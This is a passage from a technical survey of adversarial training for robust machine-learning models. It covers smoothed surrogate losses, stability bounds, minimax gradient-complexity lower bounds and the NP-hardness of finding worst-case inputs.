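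Training has to estimate the average inside the logarithm by sampling, which biases the gradient. Taking 1,024 samples per example would make the bias small but require a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues instead draw a random number of samples, usually one or two and occasionally up to 1,024, and reweight the results so that the expected gradient is the same as with 1,024. This takes about 5.5 samples on average but increases the variance.

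If the loss is bounded and smooth in the parameters, they can use this estimator to find an approximate stationary point with about 1/τ⁴ samples, up to logarithmic factors. At a fixed μ, the number of samples robust training needs therefore grows at the same rate as for ordinary stochastic training. The theorem doesn't require the loss to be concave in the input.

The fixed μ is a serious limitation, because random perturbations are poor attacks in high dimensions. In the 784-pixel example, a random perturbation typically changes the loss by about 0.02, and the best of a million raises it by only about 0.1. The exponentials also vary enormously when μ is large, already ranging from 1 to 22,000 for losses between 0 and 1 and μ = 10. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can cause numerical errors and suggest a quadratic penalty as more stable. They illustrate their method on a one-dimensional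 network with 10,000 grid points, where sampling the whole ball is easy.

### Entropy in the transport cost

The same idea can soften the penalised surrogate. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measure the distance between distributions by the Sinkhorn distance, which adds an entropy term with weight s to the Wasserstein transport cost. For the cost ½‖z − x‖², the surrogate for a fixed γ becomes

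γs·log E[ exp(ℓ(θ; z)/(γs)) ], with z drawn from a Gaussian with mean x and variance s in each coordinate.

The Gaussian replaces the explicit penalty by making distant inputs unlikely. As s shrinks to zero, the Sinkhorn surrogate approaches the penalised one. If the loss is bounded and its parameter gradients have length at most G, the Sinkhorn surrogate is smooth for every positive γ, with smoothness constant at most L_θθ + G²/(γs).

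It matters here that the loss is bounded, because for the squared loss ½(θx − y)² the smoothed surrogate is still infinite when γ is below θ². Above θ², it equals the penalised surrogate plus (γs/2)·log(γ/(γ − θ²)). In the earlier example with γ = 4, setting s = 0.1 raises the surrogate from 0.67 to 0.72.

For losses that are convex in the parameters, Wang and colleagues' method needs about 1/τ² samples to come within τ of the minimum, nearly as few as ordinary training. *Distributionally Robust Schrödinger Bridge* (2026) applies the same formula to steering a random process whose starting distribution is uncertain.

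### Gaussian noise on the input

ReLU networks violate the smoothness assumption of the penalised surrogate, and noise can repair this. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, replace the loss by its average over Gaussian noise Z with standard deviation σ in each coordinate:

ℓ̂(θ; x) = E[ ℓ(θ; x + Z) ]

If the loss lies between 0 and M, they prove that ℓ̂ is smooth in the input with constant 2M/σ², whatever the network. That constant is about four times larger than necessary. The second derivative of ℓ̂ in any direction is the average of ℓ(θ; x + Z)(N² − 1)/σ², where N is a standard normal variable, and this average is at most 0.484M/σ² in absolute value.

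A penalty γ above 2M/σ² therefore makes the inner search strongly concave. When M = 10 and σ = 0.1, the threshold is 2,000, far below the bounds of more than a million that Sinha and colleagues computed for their MNIST networks.

But with such a penalty, the adversary can move an input very little. By a similar calculation, the gradient of ℓ̂ in the input has length at most 0.4M/σ. The penalised attack moves an input by this length divided by γ, a distance of less than 0.2σ. The sharper constant raises this limit to about 0.82σ. M cancels, so rescaling the loss doesn't raise the limit. With σ = 0.1, the adversary can move an image of 784 pixels by at most 0.02, or 0.08 with the sharper constant, while the noise typically moves it by σ√784 = 2.8.

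Most of the guaranteed robustness therefore comes from the noise. The smoothed loss has a gradient of at most 0.4M/σ, so moving an input by ε raises this loss by at most 0.4Mε/σ, with or without adversarial training. More noise strengthens this guarantee but makes the images harder to classify.

Yang and colleagues also prove that noise never increases the worst-case loss for a given distributional budget, but their budget covers both the adversary's movement and the noise. When the training examples are far apart, the noise alone uses about σ²d/2 of it. The theorem compares a noisy model facing a restricted adversary with an ordinary model facing an unrestricted one, so it doesn't show that noise helps against the same attack.

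Averaging over input noise also leaves some kinks in the loss as a function of the parameters. At x = 0, the average output of the ReLU unit max(0, w(x + Z)) is about 0.4σ|w|, which has a kink at w = 0. Yang and colleagues give the same convergence rate as for penalised training, but they separately assume that the smoothed loss is smooth in the parameters.

Their algorithm averages over r noisy copies at each of K inner steps and again for the parameter update, so a training step takes r(K + 1) pairs of passes. With K = 10 and r = 4, this is 44 pairs instead of 11. The classifier also has to process several noisy copies of each input after training.

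### The Moreau envelope

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, smooth the average worst-case loss R directly in the parameters. Its Moreau envelope is

M(u) = min over θ of { R(θ) + (p/2)‖θ − u‖² }

The minimising θ, written θ(u), is the proximal point of u. The gradient of the envelope is p(u − θ(u)), and if R is convex, the envelope is smooth with constant p. For R(θ) = |θ|, the envelope is the Huber function with λ = 1/p. If the gradients of R have length at most G, the envelope lies below R by at most G²/(2p). The envelope has the same global minima as R, because θ(u) = u at a global minimum, whereas the soft maximum may have different ones.

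The worst-case loss of a neural network is not convex in the parameters, but its downward curvature is limited. If the loss is L_θθ-smooth at each fixed input, adding (L_θθ/2)‖θ‖² makes it convex, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. Functions with this property are weakly convex. For p above L_θθ, the envelope is smooth with constant

max{ p, pL_θθ/(p − L_θθ) }.

With L_θθ = 10, this is 20 for p = 20 but 110 for p = 11. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks because their losses are not smooth in the parameters.

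The envelope only moves the kinks into the inner problem. Finding θ(u) means minimising the sum of R and a quadratic, and this sum is strongly convex but still has all the kinks of R. A stochastic subgradient method needs on the order of G²/τ² steps to compute one gradient of the envelope to accuracy τ, and each step needs its own adversarial examples. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Arora, 2024) also points out this extra computation.

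Xiao, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless say that their algorithm adds no computational overhead. It runs several SGD steps on the inner problem, moves u part of the way towards the result, and repeats. Their argument about overhead applies to convex losses, with p shrinking like 1/√n as the number of examples n grows. For neural networks, p cannot shrink this way because it has to stay above L_θθ.

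### EntropySGD

Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, apply EntropySGD, an optimiser designed to find flat regions of the loss. It minimises

−log ∫ exp( −R(θ′) − (p/2)‖θ − θ′‖² ) dθ′

This resembles the Moreau envelope, but with a soft minimum instead of an exact one. The gradient is p times the difference between θ and the mean of θ′ under the density proportional to the exponential. The Hessian is pI − p²Σ, where Σ is the covariance of that density. Kanai and colleagues bound the smoothness constant by p + p²·sup‖Σ‖ on any bounded set of parameters. Upward curvature never exceeds p, because subtracting p²Σ cannot increase it. The theorem requires only a non-negative loss, so it covers ReLU networks.

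The change to the objective is harder to control. For R(θ) = |θ| and p = 10, after removing a constant, the surrogate is 0.235 above |θ| at zero and 0.05 below it far from zero. With m parameters, the error can be as large as G√(m/p) + G²/(2p), which is too large to be useful for a network with millions of parameters.

Training estimates the mean of θ′ with noisy gradient steps, 20 or 30 for each update of θ in these experiments. Running time was almost the same as for SGD, presumably because these steps replaced ordinary training steps. The table shows accuracy under attack, in per cent. AWP is adversarial weight perturbation, which flattens the loss by training with slightly worsened parameters. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers.

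| Dataset, network and attack | SGD | EntropySGD | AWP | AWP and EntropySGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, AutoAttack | 48.0 | 49.2 | 49.9 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, AutoAttack | 51.9 | 53.3 | 53.2 | 54.72 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18, PGD | 53.1 | 59.1 | 59.3 | 59.91 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, PGD | 27.66 | 28.69 | 30.95 | 30.9 |

EntropySGD improved on SGD in every row. Kanai and colleagues used test-set accuracy to choose when to stop training, so all the figures are probably somewhat too high. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from removing kinks. Flat regions tend to improve accuracy on new data in ordinary training too, and AWP did at least about as well, though it has no smoothness theorem.

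### Why kinks can cause overfitting

Smoothness also affects how well a model does on new data. Suppose we run the same training algorithm on two datasets of n examples that differ in only one example. The algorithm is uniformly stable if the two models have nearly the same expected loss on every possible example. The largest difference in expected loss bounds the expected gap between training and test loss.

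For a smooth convex loss, a sufficiently short gradient step on the same example never moves the two models further apart. They can separate only when SGD draws the example on which their training sets differ, which happens about once in n steps. If gradients have length at most G, then after T steps of size η the expected gap in their losses is at most 2G²ηT/n, which goes to zero as n grows for fixed η and T.

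At a kink, a step on the same example can push the models apart. Take the loss |θ| with a step size of 0.1. If one model is at 0.01 and the other at −0.01, they move to −0.09 and 0.09, and their distance grows from 0.02 to 0.18. This can happen at any step, not just one in n. Xiao, Fan and colleagues use the leftover term 2εL_θz to limit how much the distance can grow, which gives

expected gap ≤ G(2εL_θz + 2G/n)·ηT.

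The first term doesn't shrink with more data. With G = L_θz = 1, ε = 0.03, n = 50,000 and ηT = 10, it is 0.6 and the second term is 0.0004.

The bound on the gap also gives a reason to stop early. Longer training reduces the optimisation error, which Xiao, Fan and colleagues bound by D²/(ηT) + G²η, where D is the distance from the start to the solution. With D = 1 and the other values as before, the sum of the two bounds is smallest when ηT is about 4, compared with about 158 without an adversary. Averaging the parameters over the whole run halves the bound on the gap.

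In one example, the distance between the two models grows at least like εL_θz·η√T, so some extra term is unavoidable in general. It is not known whether the true growth is closer to √T or to T. The extra term disappears if the inner problem is strongly concave.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, robust test accuracy began to fall at around epoch 100, while robust training accuracy kept rising. With a fixed step size, robust test accuracy fell faster for larger ε. This agrees with the bound but doesn't show that kinks cause the overfitting.

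### What the envelope removes

Gradient descent on a smooth envelope avoids the extra separation. For weakly convex losses and shrinking step sizes, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues reduce the bound from order T^q·ε + T^q/n to order T^q/n, where q is between 0 and 1. In a toy problem with a non-smooth loss and ten-dimensional Gaussian data, the gap quickly approached zero with the envelope method but did not vanish with SGD as the number of examples rose to 100,000.

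On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, robust test accuracy no longer fell late in training. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. TRADES adds a penalty to the clean loss for how much the prediction changes under attack.

| Training | Adversarial loss | TRADES loss |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 50.80% | 51.91% |
| Envelope method | 51.66% | 55.23% |
| SGD, extra data | 58.41% | 59.45% |
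| Envelope method, extra data | 59.14% | 62.76% |

The envelope method added less than one point with the usual adversarial loss and about three with TRADES. Extra data added about 7.5 points in each case. The two gains nearly add up when the methods are combined, and Xiao, Zhang and colleagues take this as support for the two separate terms in the bound.

Much of the improvement may come from averaging parameters. In the experiments, u is the running average of the inner solutions, with the default weights of ordinary weight averaging. If u is instead set to each inner solution, the method still minimises the envelope but does no better than SGD. Ordinary weight averaging reaches comparable accuracy and also helped PGD training in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

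The experiments are also far from meeting the theorem's conditions, which require the error in each inner solution to shrink like 1/n. For convex losses, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues put the number of iterations at the order of n², or 2.5 billion for 50,000 images, ignoring constants. Their training runs of 200 epochs processed only 10 million images.

Zhang and colleagues obtain sharper results for two-layer networks with smooth activation functions and width at least of order η²T². For exact attacks, their stability bound for ordinary adversarial training is of order η√T + ηT/n, and using the envelope removes the first term. The penalty p must be large for the envelope to stay close to the worst-case loss. When they choose the step size and p to balance all the errors, their bounds on the robust test loss shrink as 1/√T for both methods.

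## How many gradient evaluations robustness adds

The penalised surrogate has explicit constants, so we can count how many more gradient evaluations it needs than ordinary training. It needs more because it is less smooth than the loss, which increases the number of training steps, and because every step includes an inner search.

With the penalty, the adversary's objective curves downward by at least γ − L_zz and at most γ + L_zz, which gives a condition number of

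κ = (γ + L_zz)/(γ − L_zz).

Each ascent step divides the distance to the maximiser by at least γ/L_zz, so log A / log(γ/L_zz) steps are enough to divide it by A. This is about (κ/2)·log A steps when κ is large.

The following table uses A = 1,000 and sets all four smoothness constants of the loss to L, assuming Δ and σ are the same as in ordinary training. One evaluation is a pair of passes on one example.

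| Penalty γ | κ | Rise in the outer smoothness constant | Inner steps | Evaluations per training step | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10L | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 2L | 3 | 2 | 10 | 11 | 22 |
| 1.1L | 21 | 11 | 73 | 74 | 814 |
| 1.01L | 201 | 101 | 695 | 696 | 70,000 |

The overhead is the product of the columns for the smoothness constant and the evaluations per step. Close to γ = L, both grow like 1/(γ − L), so the overhead grows like 1/(γ − L)² and is infinite at γ = L. A stronger adversary therefore requires many more gradient evaluations. The penalised attack moves an input by a distance equal to the gradient norm at the perturbed input, divided by γ. For the same gradient norm, lowering γ from 10L to 1.1L moves the input about 9 times as far but multiplies the overhead by more than 180.

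A smaller tolerance τ also requires a more accurate search. Each halving of τ adds about 0.3 inner steps at γ = 10L, one at 2L and seven at 1.1L, so penalised training matches the ordinary rate only up to a factor of log(1/τ).

Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, analysed the same nested scheme for any strongly concave inner problem. With exact gradients, their bound is of order κ²LΔ/τ² times a logarithm, where L now bounds the smoothness of the objective in both variables together. One factor of κ comes from the outer smoothness constant and the other from the inner search.

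### Why √κ is enough with exact gradients

Better algorithms avoid most of this overhead. *The Complexity of Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2021) gives a method that needs about √κ·LΔ/τ² gradient evaluations, up to logarithms of κ, and proves a lower bound of the same order. At κ = 21, √κ is only about 4.6, but the constants and logarithms the bounds omit could be large.

Fewer evaluations are enough because the adversary's movement adds only upward curvature, so the downward curvature of the worst-case loss is never more than L. Adding L‖θ − u‖² for a reference point u therefore makes the problem strongly convex in θ as well as strongly concave in the perturbation. An accelerated method solves this problem in about √κ evaluations, times a logarithmic factor. The solution is the proximal point of u, which becomes the next reference point. About LΔ/τ² such rounds are enough.

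The method in *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (Zhang, Xu and So, 2026) achieves the same leading rate without a separate search in each round. Each iteration updates the parameters, the perturbation and the reference point together, using at most three gradient evaluations.

The lower bounds build on the hard functions that Carmon and colleagues used for ordinary minimisation. Each function links about LΔ/τ² coordinates in a chain. An algorithm that starts from zero discovers at most one new coordinate per gradient evaluation, and the gradient stays larger than τ until the algorithm reaches the last one. For minimax problems, one can lengthen each link by making the information pass through a path of N inner coordinates. If neighbouring coordinates interact through terms like (z_k − z_{k+1})², the smallest curvature along the path is about 1/N² times the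 largest. A condition number of κ therefore allows a path of about √κ coordinates, which brings the total to about √κ·LΔ/τ² gradient evaluations.

### Three measures of being nearly done

These bounds count the evaluations needed to make the gradient of the worst-case loss small. Other bounds in this literature use different goals, so their rates can be compared with these only if the goals are comparable.

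The second goal, optimisation stationarity, is to make the gradient of the Moreau envelope small, usually with p = 2L. If this gradient has length τ at u, then the proximal point lies within τ/(2L) of u, and the worst-case loss has a subgradient of length τ at the proximal point. This goal makes sense even at kinks. For the worst-case loss |θ| and p = 2, the envelope's gradient at θ = 0.05 is 0.1, while |θ| itself has slope 1.

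If the worst-case loss is smooth, one can convert between the two goals, but the bound gets weaker. *Tight Stochastic Condition-Number Dependence in Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Zhou, 2026) shows that the gradient at u is at most 1 + L_φ/(2L) times the envelope's gradient, where L_φ is the smoothness constant of the worst-case loss. For the penalised problem with γ = 1.1L, that factor is 6.5.

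Game stationarity, the third goal, requires a pair (θ, z) at which neither player can gain much to first order. A poor attack can easily satisfy it. Suppose the inner objective is (0.005 + 0.1θ)z, with z between 0 and 1. At θ = 0 and z = 0, the gradient is 0 in θ and 0.005 in z, so the pair is stationary to within 0.005. But the worst input is z = 1, where the gradient in θ is 0.1, as is the envelope's gradient with p = 2. Game stationarity is the wrong goal for someone who wants a low worst-case loss, because it allows the adversary to stop wherever the loss rises slowly.

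### When the adversary's gradients are noisy

With noisy gradients, the best known methods for strongly concave inner problems need about κLΔσ²/τ⁴ evaluations. One is SAPD+, an accelerated method that updates θ and z together. Until recently the best lower bound had κ^(1/3) in place of κ, so at κ = 1,000 it was smaller by a factor of 100. In September 2026, Zhou's paper and *Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and Yang, 2026) independently closed this gap by proving that the factor κ is necessary.

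Zhang, Wu and Yang take a hard minimisation problem H, again a chain of coordinates, and place it in the adversary's variable:

f(θ, z) = αH(βz) − (ν/2)‖z − cθ‖²

The numbers α, β, ν and c are positive, and ν is large enough to make f strongly concave in z. The quadratic term pulls z towards cθ. If the worst-case loss has a small gradient at θ, then H has a small gradient at βcθ, so finding such a θ also solves the hard problem.

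Only the gradient in z carries information about H, and H's contribution to it is small. At the maximiser, the gradient s of αH(βz) cancels the gradient of the quadratic term, so s = ν(z − cθ). The gradient of the worst-case loss is νc(z − cθ) = cs, so when it has size τ, s has size only τ/c. Since νc² can exceed L by at most a constant factor, and ν is close to the strong concavity constant, c can be about √κ, which makes the size of s about τ/√κ.

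The noise is designed to hide this signal. When the next coordinate of the chain is due, the gradient oracle returns zero for it with probability 1 − p and 1/p times the true value with probability p. The answer is right on average and has variance s²(1 − p)/p, if s now stands for the size of the signal. A variance of σ² permits p = s²/(s² + σ²), so the average wait for each coordinate is

1/p = 1 + σ²/s² ≈ 1 + κσ²/τ².

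The lower bound is the number of evaluations per coordinate multiplied by the number of coordinates, LΔ/τ². With κ = 100, σ = 1 and τ = 0.01, the signal is 0.001, so each coordinate takes about a million evaluations, compared with 10,000 in ordinary stochastic minimisation.

Zhou's construction uses two inner variables for each link but relies on the same weak signal. The noise affects only the gradient in z, so the bound holds even for a trainer who knows the parameter gradient exactly. The bound matches the guarantee of SAPD+ for the same goal and starting conditions. Zhang, Wu and Yang prove their bound for both the gradient itself and the envelope's gradient.

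They also consider noise that varies smoothly on average, an assumption that reduces ordinary training to 1/τ³ gradient evaluations. The minimax bound becomes κ^1.5/τ³ once τ is below about σ/√κ, and it matches the rate of a method published the same month. At looser tolerances the bound remains κ/τ⁴.

Both papers cover zero-respecting algorithms, which leave a coordinate at zero until some gradient has been nonzero there. These include SGD and most of its variants. The hard functions need more dimensions as τ shrinks. Zhang, Wu and Yang's proof requires κ ≥ 8, which corresponds to γ below about 1.29L_zz in the penalised problem. Zhou's proof requires κ ≥ 370, or γ within about 0.5% of L_zz. In training, the noise comes from sampling a differentiable loss. Zhou notes that the noise in his proof need not arise this way, and he leaves the case where it does open.

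### What is lost without strong concavity

If the inner problem is concave but has no minimum curvature, one can subtract a small term (μ/2)‖z‖² to supply some. The best choice of μ explains the rates in this case. Let D be the diameter of the adversary's set, which contains zero. The extra term changes the worst-case loss by at most μD²/2, and a change of size e can alter the envelope's gradient by about √(Le). A tolerance of τ therefore permits μ of about τ²/(LD²), which makes κ about (LD/τ)². Substituting this into √κ·LΔ/τ² and κLΔσ²/τ⁴ gives

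L²DΔ/τ³ with exact gradients and L³D²Δσ²/τ⁶ with noisy ones.

Game stationarity allows a larger μ. The extra term changes the gradient in z by at most μD, so μ can be τ/D. Then κ is LD/τ, and the number of gradient evaluations with exact gradients is of order 1/τ^2.5.

In *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, Wu, Gu and Yang (2026) prove that zero-respecting algorithms cannot beat 1/τ³ and 1/τ⁶ for optimisation stationarity. They explain that letting μ go to zero in the strongly concave lower bounds is not enough, because the worst inputs of those hard functions may then lie outside the adversary's set. Restricting the inputs to the set changes the worst-case loss and can invalidate the proof. In *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, Pan, Zheng and Li (2026) extend the 1/τ³ bound to every deterministic method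 that uses gradients, prove the 1/τ^2.5 bound for game stationarity, and give an algorithm that achieves both without a logarithmic factor.

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition relaxes strong concavity in another way. It requires that

½‖∇_z f(θ, z)‖² ≥ μ( max f(θ, ·) − f(θ, z) )

for every z. The gradient can vanish only where f is at its maximum, so there are no false peaks, but f need not be concave and there can be many maximisers. For example, −½(z₁ + z₂)² satisfies the condition with μ = 2, although it is flat along the line z₁ + z₂ = 0. Gradient ascent still converges geometrically under this condition, and the worst-case loss still has a gradient.

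However, acceleration no longer helps. Pan and Li (2026) prove in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex–PŁ Minimax Optimization* that every deterministic gradient method needs on the order of κLΔ/τ² evaluations in the worst case, and an existing method achieves this bound. The same gap exists in plain minimisation, where accelerated methods need about √κ steps per digit of accuracy for strongly convex functions and no method does better than κ under the PŁ condition. In the worst-case functions, a path of N inner coordinates can have a PŁ constant of about 1/N instead of 1/N², so the path can be κ coordinates long.

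The next table gives the best possible rates, leaving out L, Δ, D, σ and logarithms.

| Inner problem | Goal | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | Gradient | 1/τ² | 1/τ⁴ |
| Strongly concave | Envelope | √κ/τ² | κ/τ⁴ |
| PŁ condition | Gradient | κ/τ² | |
| Concave | Envelope | 1/τ³ | 1/τ⁶ |
| Concave | Game | 1/τ^2.5 | |

Halving the tolerance multiplies the number of gradient evaluations by 4 or 16 in the first three rows, but by 8 or 64 for optimisation stationarity with a concave inner problem.

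Mądry and colleagues found that searches from different starting points reach nearly equal losses in neural networks, which may seem closer to the PŁ condition. But they confined their adversary to a ball, while Pan and Li's can choose any z. A search on a ball can stop at the boundary with a large gradient, and the PŁ inequality alone doesn't show that the loss there is the maximum.

### One adversary or one for each example

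The stochastic bounds concern problems of the form

minimise over θ the maximum over z of the average of fᵢ(θ, z).

The adversary's variable z is shared across all the data. Zhang, Xu and So list applications in which z assigns weights to examples or groups, and it could also be a single perturbation added to every image. Adversarial training instead chooses a separate zᵢ to maximise the loss on each example, then minimises the average of those maxima. These two objectives can be very different. If two examples have the losses θδ and −θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, the average loss is zero for every θ when they share δ, but its maximum is |θ| when each has its own.

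With exact gradients, the difference doesn't affect the rate. Suppose we stack the n perturbations into a single long vector and measure its length by the root-mean-square over the examples. The stacked problem then has the same smoothness and strong concavity constants as a single example, so the √κ method applies. Each evaluation takes n pairs of passes, as an ordinary full-batch gradient does, and the method must store one perturbation per example.

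The √κ lower bound also applies here, because the two problems coincide when the training set has one example. Any f whose curvature in z lies between −L and −μ can be written as a penalised loss. Adding (γ/2)‖z‖² to f, with γ = (L + μ)/2, gives a loss with L_zz = (L − μ)/2, and (γ + L_zz)/(γ − L_zz) is again L/μ. So a factor of √κ is unavoidable for smooth losses in general, though a particular network may be easier than the hard functions used to prove the bound.

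Stacking works poorly for stochastic training because a randomly drawn example provides the gradient for only one of the n perturbations. The variance of the stacked gradient therefore grows in proportion to n, which would make a bound like κσ²/τ⁴ useless for 50,000 images.

But unlike a shared adversary, adversarial training can compute the exact gradient in an example's input once it has drawn that example, and it can search for any number of steps. It therefore avoids the weak, noisy signal behind the κ/τ⁴ lower bound.

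We can work out what this advantage is worth. Let M be the envelope of the average surrogate with p = 2L_θθ, let θ̂ be the proximal point of the current θ, and let g be the parameter gradient at the perturbation that the search returned. Trying θ̂ as a candidate in the definition of M shows that the step −ηg changes M by at most

2L_θθη⟨g, θ̂ − θ⟩ + L_θθη²‖g‖².

Suppose the search falls short of the maximum by at most e. Because the loss at a fixed input has limited curvature, and θ̂ minimises the surrogate plus a quadratic, the inner product is on average at most e − ‖∇M(θ)‖²/(4L_θθ). Adding up T steps with the best constant η bounds the average expected squared gradient of M by

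4G√(L_θθΔ/T) + 4L_θθe,

where G is a bound on the root-mean-square length of g. It is therefore enough to take

T = 64G²L_θθΔ/τ⁴ and e = τ²/(8L_θθ).

To within a factor of 2, the convergence theorem of Sinha and colleagues gives the same expression for T, with L_φ in place of L_θθ and σ² in place of G². The outer smoothness constant no longer rises. At γ = 1.1L, the overhead falls from 814 to about 74 if G is close to σ and we ignore the factor of 2. In this analysis, the overhead of 814 guarantees a small gradient at θ itself, while the overhead of 74 guarantees one at a nearby point. An accelerated search would replace the factor κ in the number of inner steps with √κ.

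| Inner problem | Shared adversary, lower bound | Separate adversaries, this method |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | κ/τ⁴ | √κ·log(1/τ)/τ⁴ |
| Concave | 1/τ⁶ | 1/τ⁵ |

The last entry follows because accelerated ascent on a smooth concave function gets within e of the maximum in about D√(L_zz/e) steps, and for the required e this number is proportional to 1/τ. The derivation uses concavity only to find a perturbation within e of the maximum. It would hold for any loss that is smooth in the parameters if some other search could guarantee the same accuracy.

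### When the inner problem can only be sampled

Some robust objectives have noise inside each example's problem as well. One is the soft maximum over a ball, which takes the logarithm of an average over random perturbations. Researchers call this kind of problem conditional stochastic optimisation, because it applies a nonlinear function to an average that depends on the example drawn. Another objective with inner noise averages the loss over Gaussian noise before attacking it.

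*Biased Stochastic First-Order Methods for Conditional Stochastic Optimization* (2020) explains that one cannot, in general, construct unbiased gradients with reasonable variance for such problems. Its method averages a batch of inner samples, which leaves some bias, and needs about 1/τ⁶ samples in the smooth case. *Debiasing Conditional Stochastic Optimization* (2023) gives the usual figure as 1/τ⁵ and improves on it by using extrapolation to correct the bias.

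*Stochastic Optimization Algorithms for Problems with Controllable Biased Oracles* (2023) puts this in a general form that also covers adversarial training. SGD needs about 1/τ⁴ gradients, and the total work is that number times the work needed to reduce the bias of one gradient to about τ. If the bias falls like one over the square root of the number of inner samples, each gradient needs about 1/τ² samples and the total is about 1/τ⁶. In the penalised problem, the bias comes from stopping the ascent early and shrinks geometrically with the number of steps, so each gradient needs only about log(1/τ) steps.

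Multilevel methods, such as the random sample sizes that Wang and colleagues use for their soft maximum, reduce the computation needed for sampling. Hu, Wang and colleagues study such methods more generally in *Multi-level Monte-Carlo Gradient Methods for Stochastic Optimization with Biased Oracles* (2024). *Contextual Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2023) applies the technique to problems in which every context has its own inner problem, even if there are infinitely many contexts. In meta-learning, where a model learns to adapt to new tasks and each task has its own inner problem, the complexity does not depend on the number of tasks. Likewise, the number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula for T.

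The number of inner problems may not matter, but each sampled one still needs its own search. Bouscary, Zhang and Amin consider this too computationally demanding, so in *Reducing Contextual Stochastic Bilevel Optimization via Structured Function Approximation* they approximate all the inner solutions with a combination of fixed basis functions. The counterpart in adversarial training would be a single model that produces a perturbation for any image. That would avoid the separate searches, but the model's weights would be a shared adversary with noisy gradients, which is the setting of the κ/τ⁴ lower bound. Its perturbations could also be weaker than those from separate searches, and training on them would then underestimate the worst-case loss.

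## Smooth problems that are still hard

The guarantees for the inner search so far have relied on concavity, or at least on the absence of false peaks. Smoothness alone is not enough, because finding the worst input is NP-hard for some smooth losses. If an algorithm could always find it in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size), then every problem whose solutions are quick to check could also be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

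### A quadratic over a box and over a ball

Suppose we have n points, some of them connected in pairs, and want to split them into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between the groups. This is the max-cut problem, and it is NP-hard. To turn it into a smooth problem, give each point a coordinate δᵢ between −1 and 1 and maximise

h(δ) = ¼ Σ (δᵢ − δⱼ)², summed over connected pairs.

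Since h is convex, it reaches its maximum at a corner of the box, where every coordinate is 1 or −1. Each connection adds 1 to h there if its ends are in different groups and 0 otherwise, so the maximum is the size of the largest cut. Max-cut remains NP-hard when no point has more than three connections, and in that case h is 3-smooth, however many points there are.

The function h is also the squared loss of a linear model with targets of zero and one output, (xᵢ − xⱼ)/√2, for each connected pair. At the input zero, the highest loss an ℓ∞ adversary with radius 1 can reach is the size of the largest cut. A linear model with a single output has a formula for the worst input, but one with many outputs may not. *A new polynomially solvable class of quadratic optimization problems with box constraints* (Hladík, Černý and Rada, 2019) proves that the maximisation takes polynomial time if the rank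 of the quadratic, here at most the number of outputs, is fixed, but the exponent grows with the rank. With ten outputs and 784 pixels, the number of corners that could be optimal can exceed 10²⁰.

Maximising a concave quadratic over a box is easy, but Hladík and colleagues note that upward curvature in a single direction is enough to make the problem NP-hard. Even approximating a local optimum is NP-hard, according to *On Exact and Inexact RLT and SDP-RLT Relaxations of Quadratic Programs* (2023).

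The same problem is easy over a Euclidean ball. *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Trust Region Problems* (2014) gives a method that takes about as long as computing one largest eigenvalue. This is possible because, for a quadratic loss, the worst perturbation in the ball also maximises the penalised objective for some γ that is at least the largest curvature, and the objective is concave for that γ. Only γ is unknown. Raising it shortens the penalised perturbation, so bisection finds the γ that gives length ε, except in a degenerate case that needs separate treatment.

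For three points that are all connected, the largest cut is 2. The smallest ball that contains the box has radius √3, and the maximum of h over it is 2.25, at points such as (1.22, −1.22, 0) that lie outside the box. So the ball gives an upper bound that is quick to compute but not exact.

Adding linear constraints to the ball can make the problem hard again. *Trust Region Subproblem with a Fixed Number of Additional Linear Inequality Constraints* (2013) shows that the problem can still be solved in polynomial time with a fixed number of these constraints, but is NP-hard with arbitrarily many. This matters for images because a Euclidean adversary who must keep every pixel between black and white faces two such constraints per pixel.

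Maximising over the ball can also be hard when the loss is not quadratic. One example is the sum of 2δᵢ²δⱼ² over the connected pairs of points in a graph. By a 1965 theorem of Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus, its maximum over the unit ball is 1 − 1/k, where k is the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to one another. Finding k is NP-hard, so finding the maximum is too.

### Hiding a logic puzzle in a ReLU network

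The standard proof of NP-hardness for ReLU networks starts from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, turned such formulas into networks. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found errors in the proof, repaired it and gave a simpler version with one hidden layer.

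Their network has an input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each of n variables, where 1 stands for true. For clause j, let sⱼ be the sum of its three terms, counting xᵢ for a variable and 1 − xᵢ for a negated one. The output is

Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ max(0, 1 − sⱼ).

Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, and each clause takes one. The first sum is at most n/2 and equals n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. At such a point, the second sum is zero only if every clause contains a true term. The output can therefore reach n/2 if and only if the formula has a solution. The inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point whose coordinates are all ½, so an attack that always found the worst input would solve 3-SAT.

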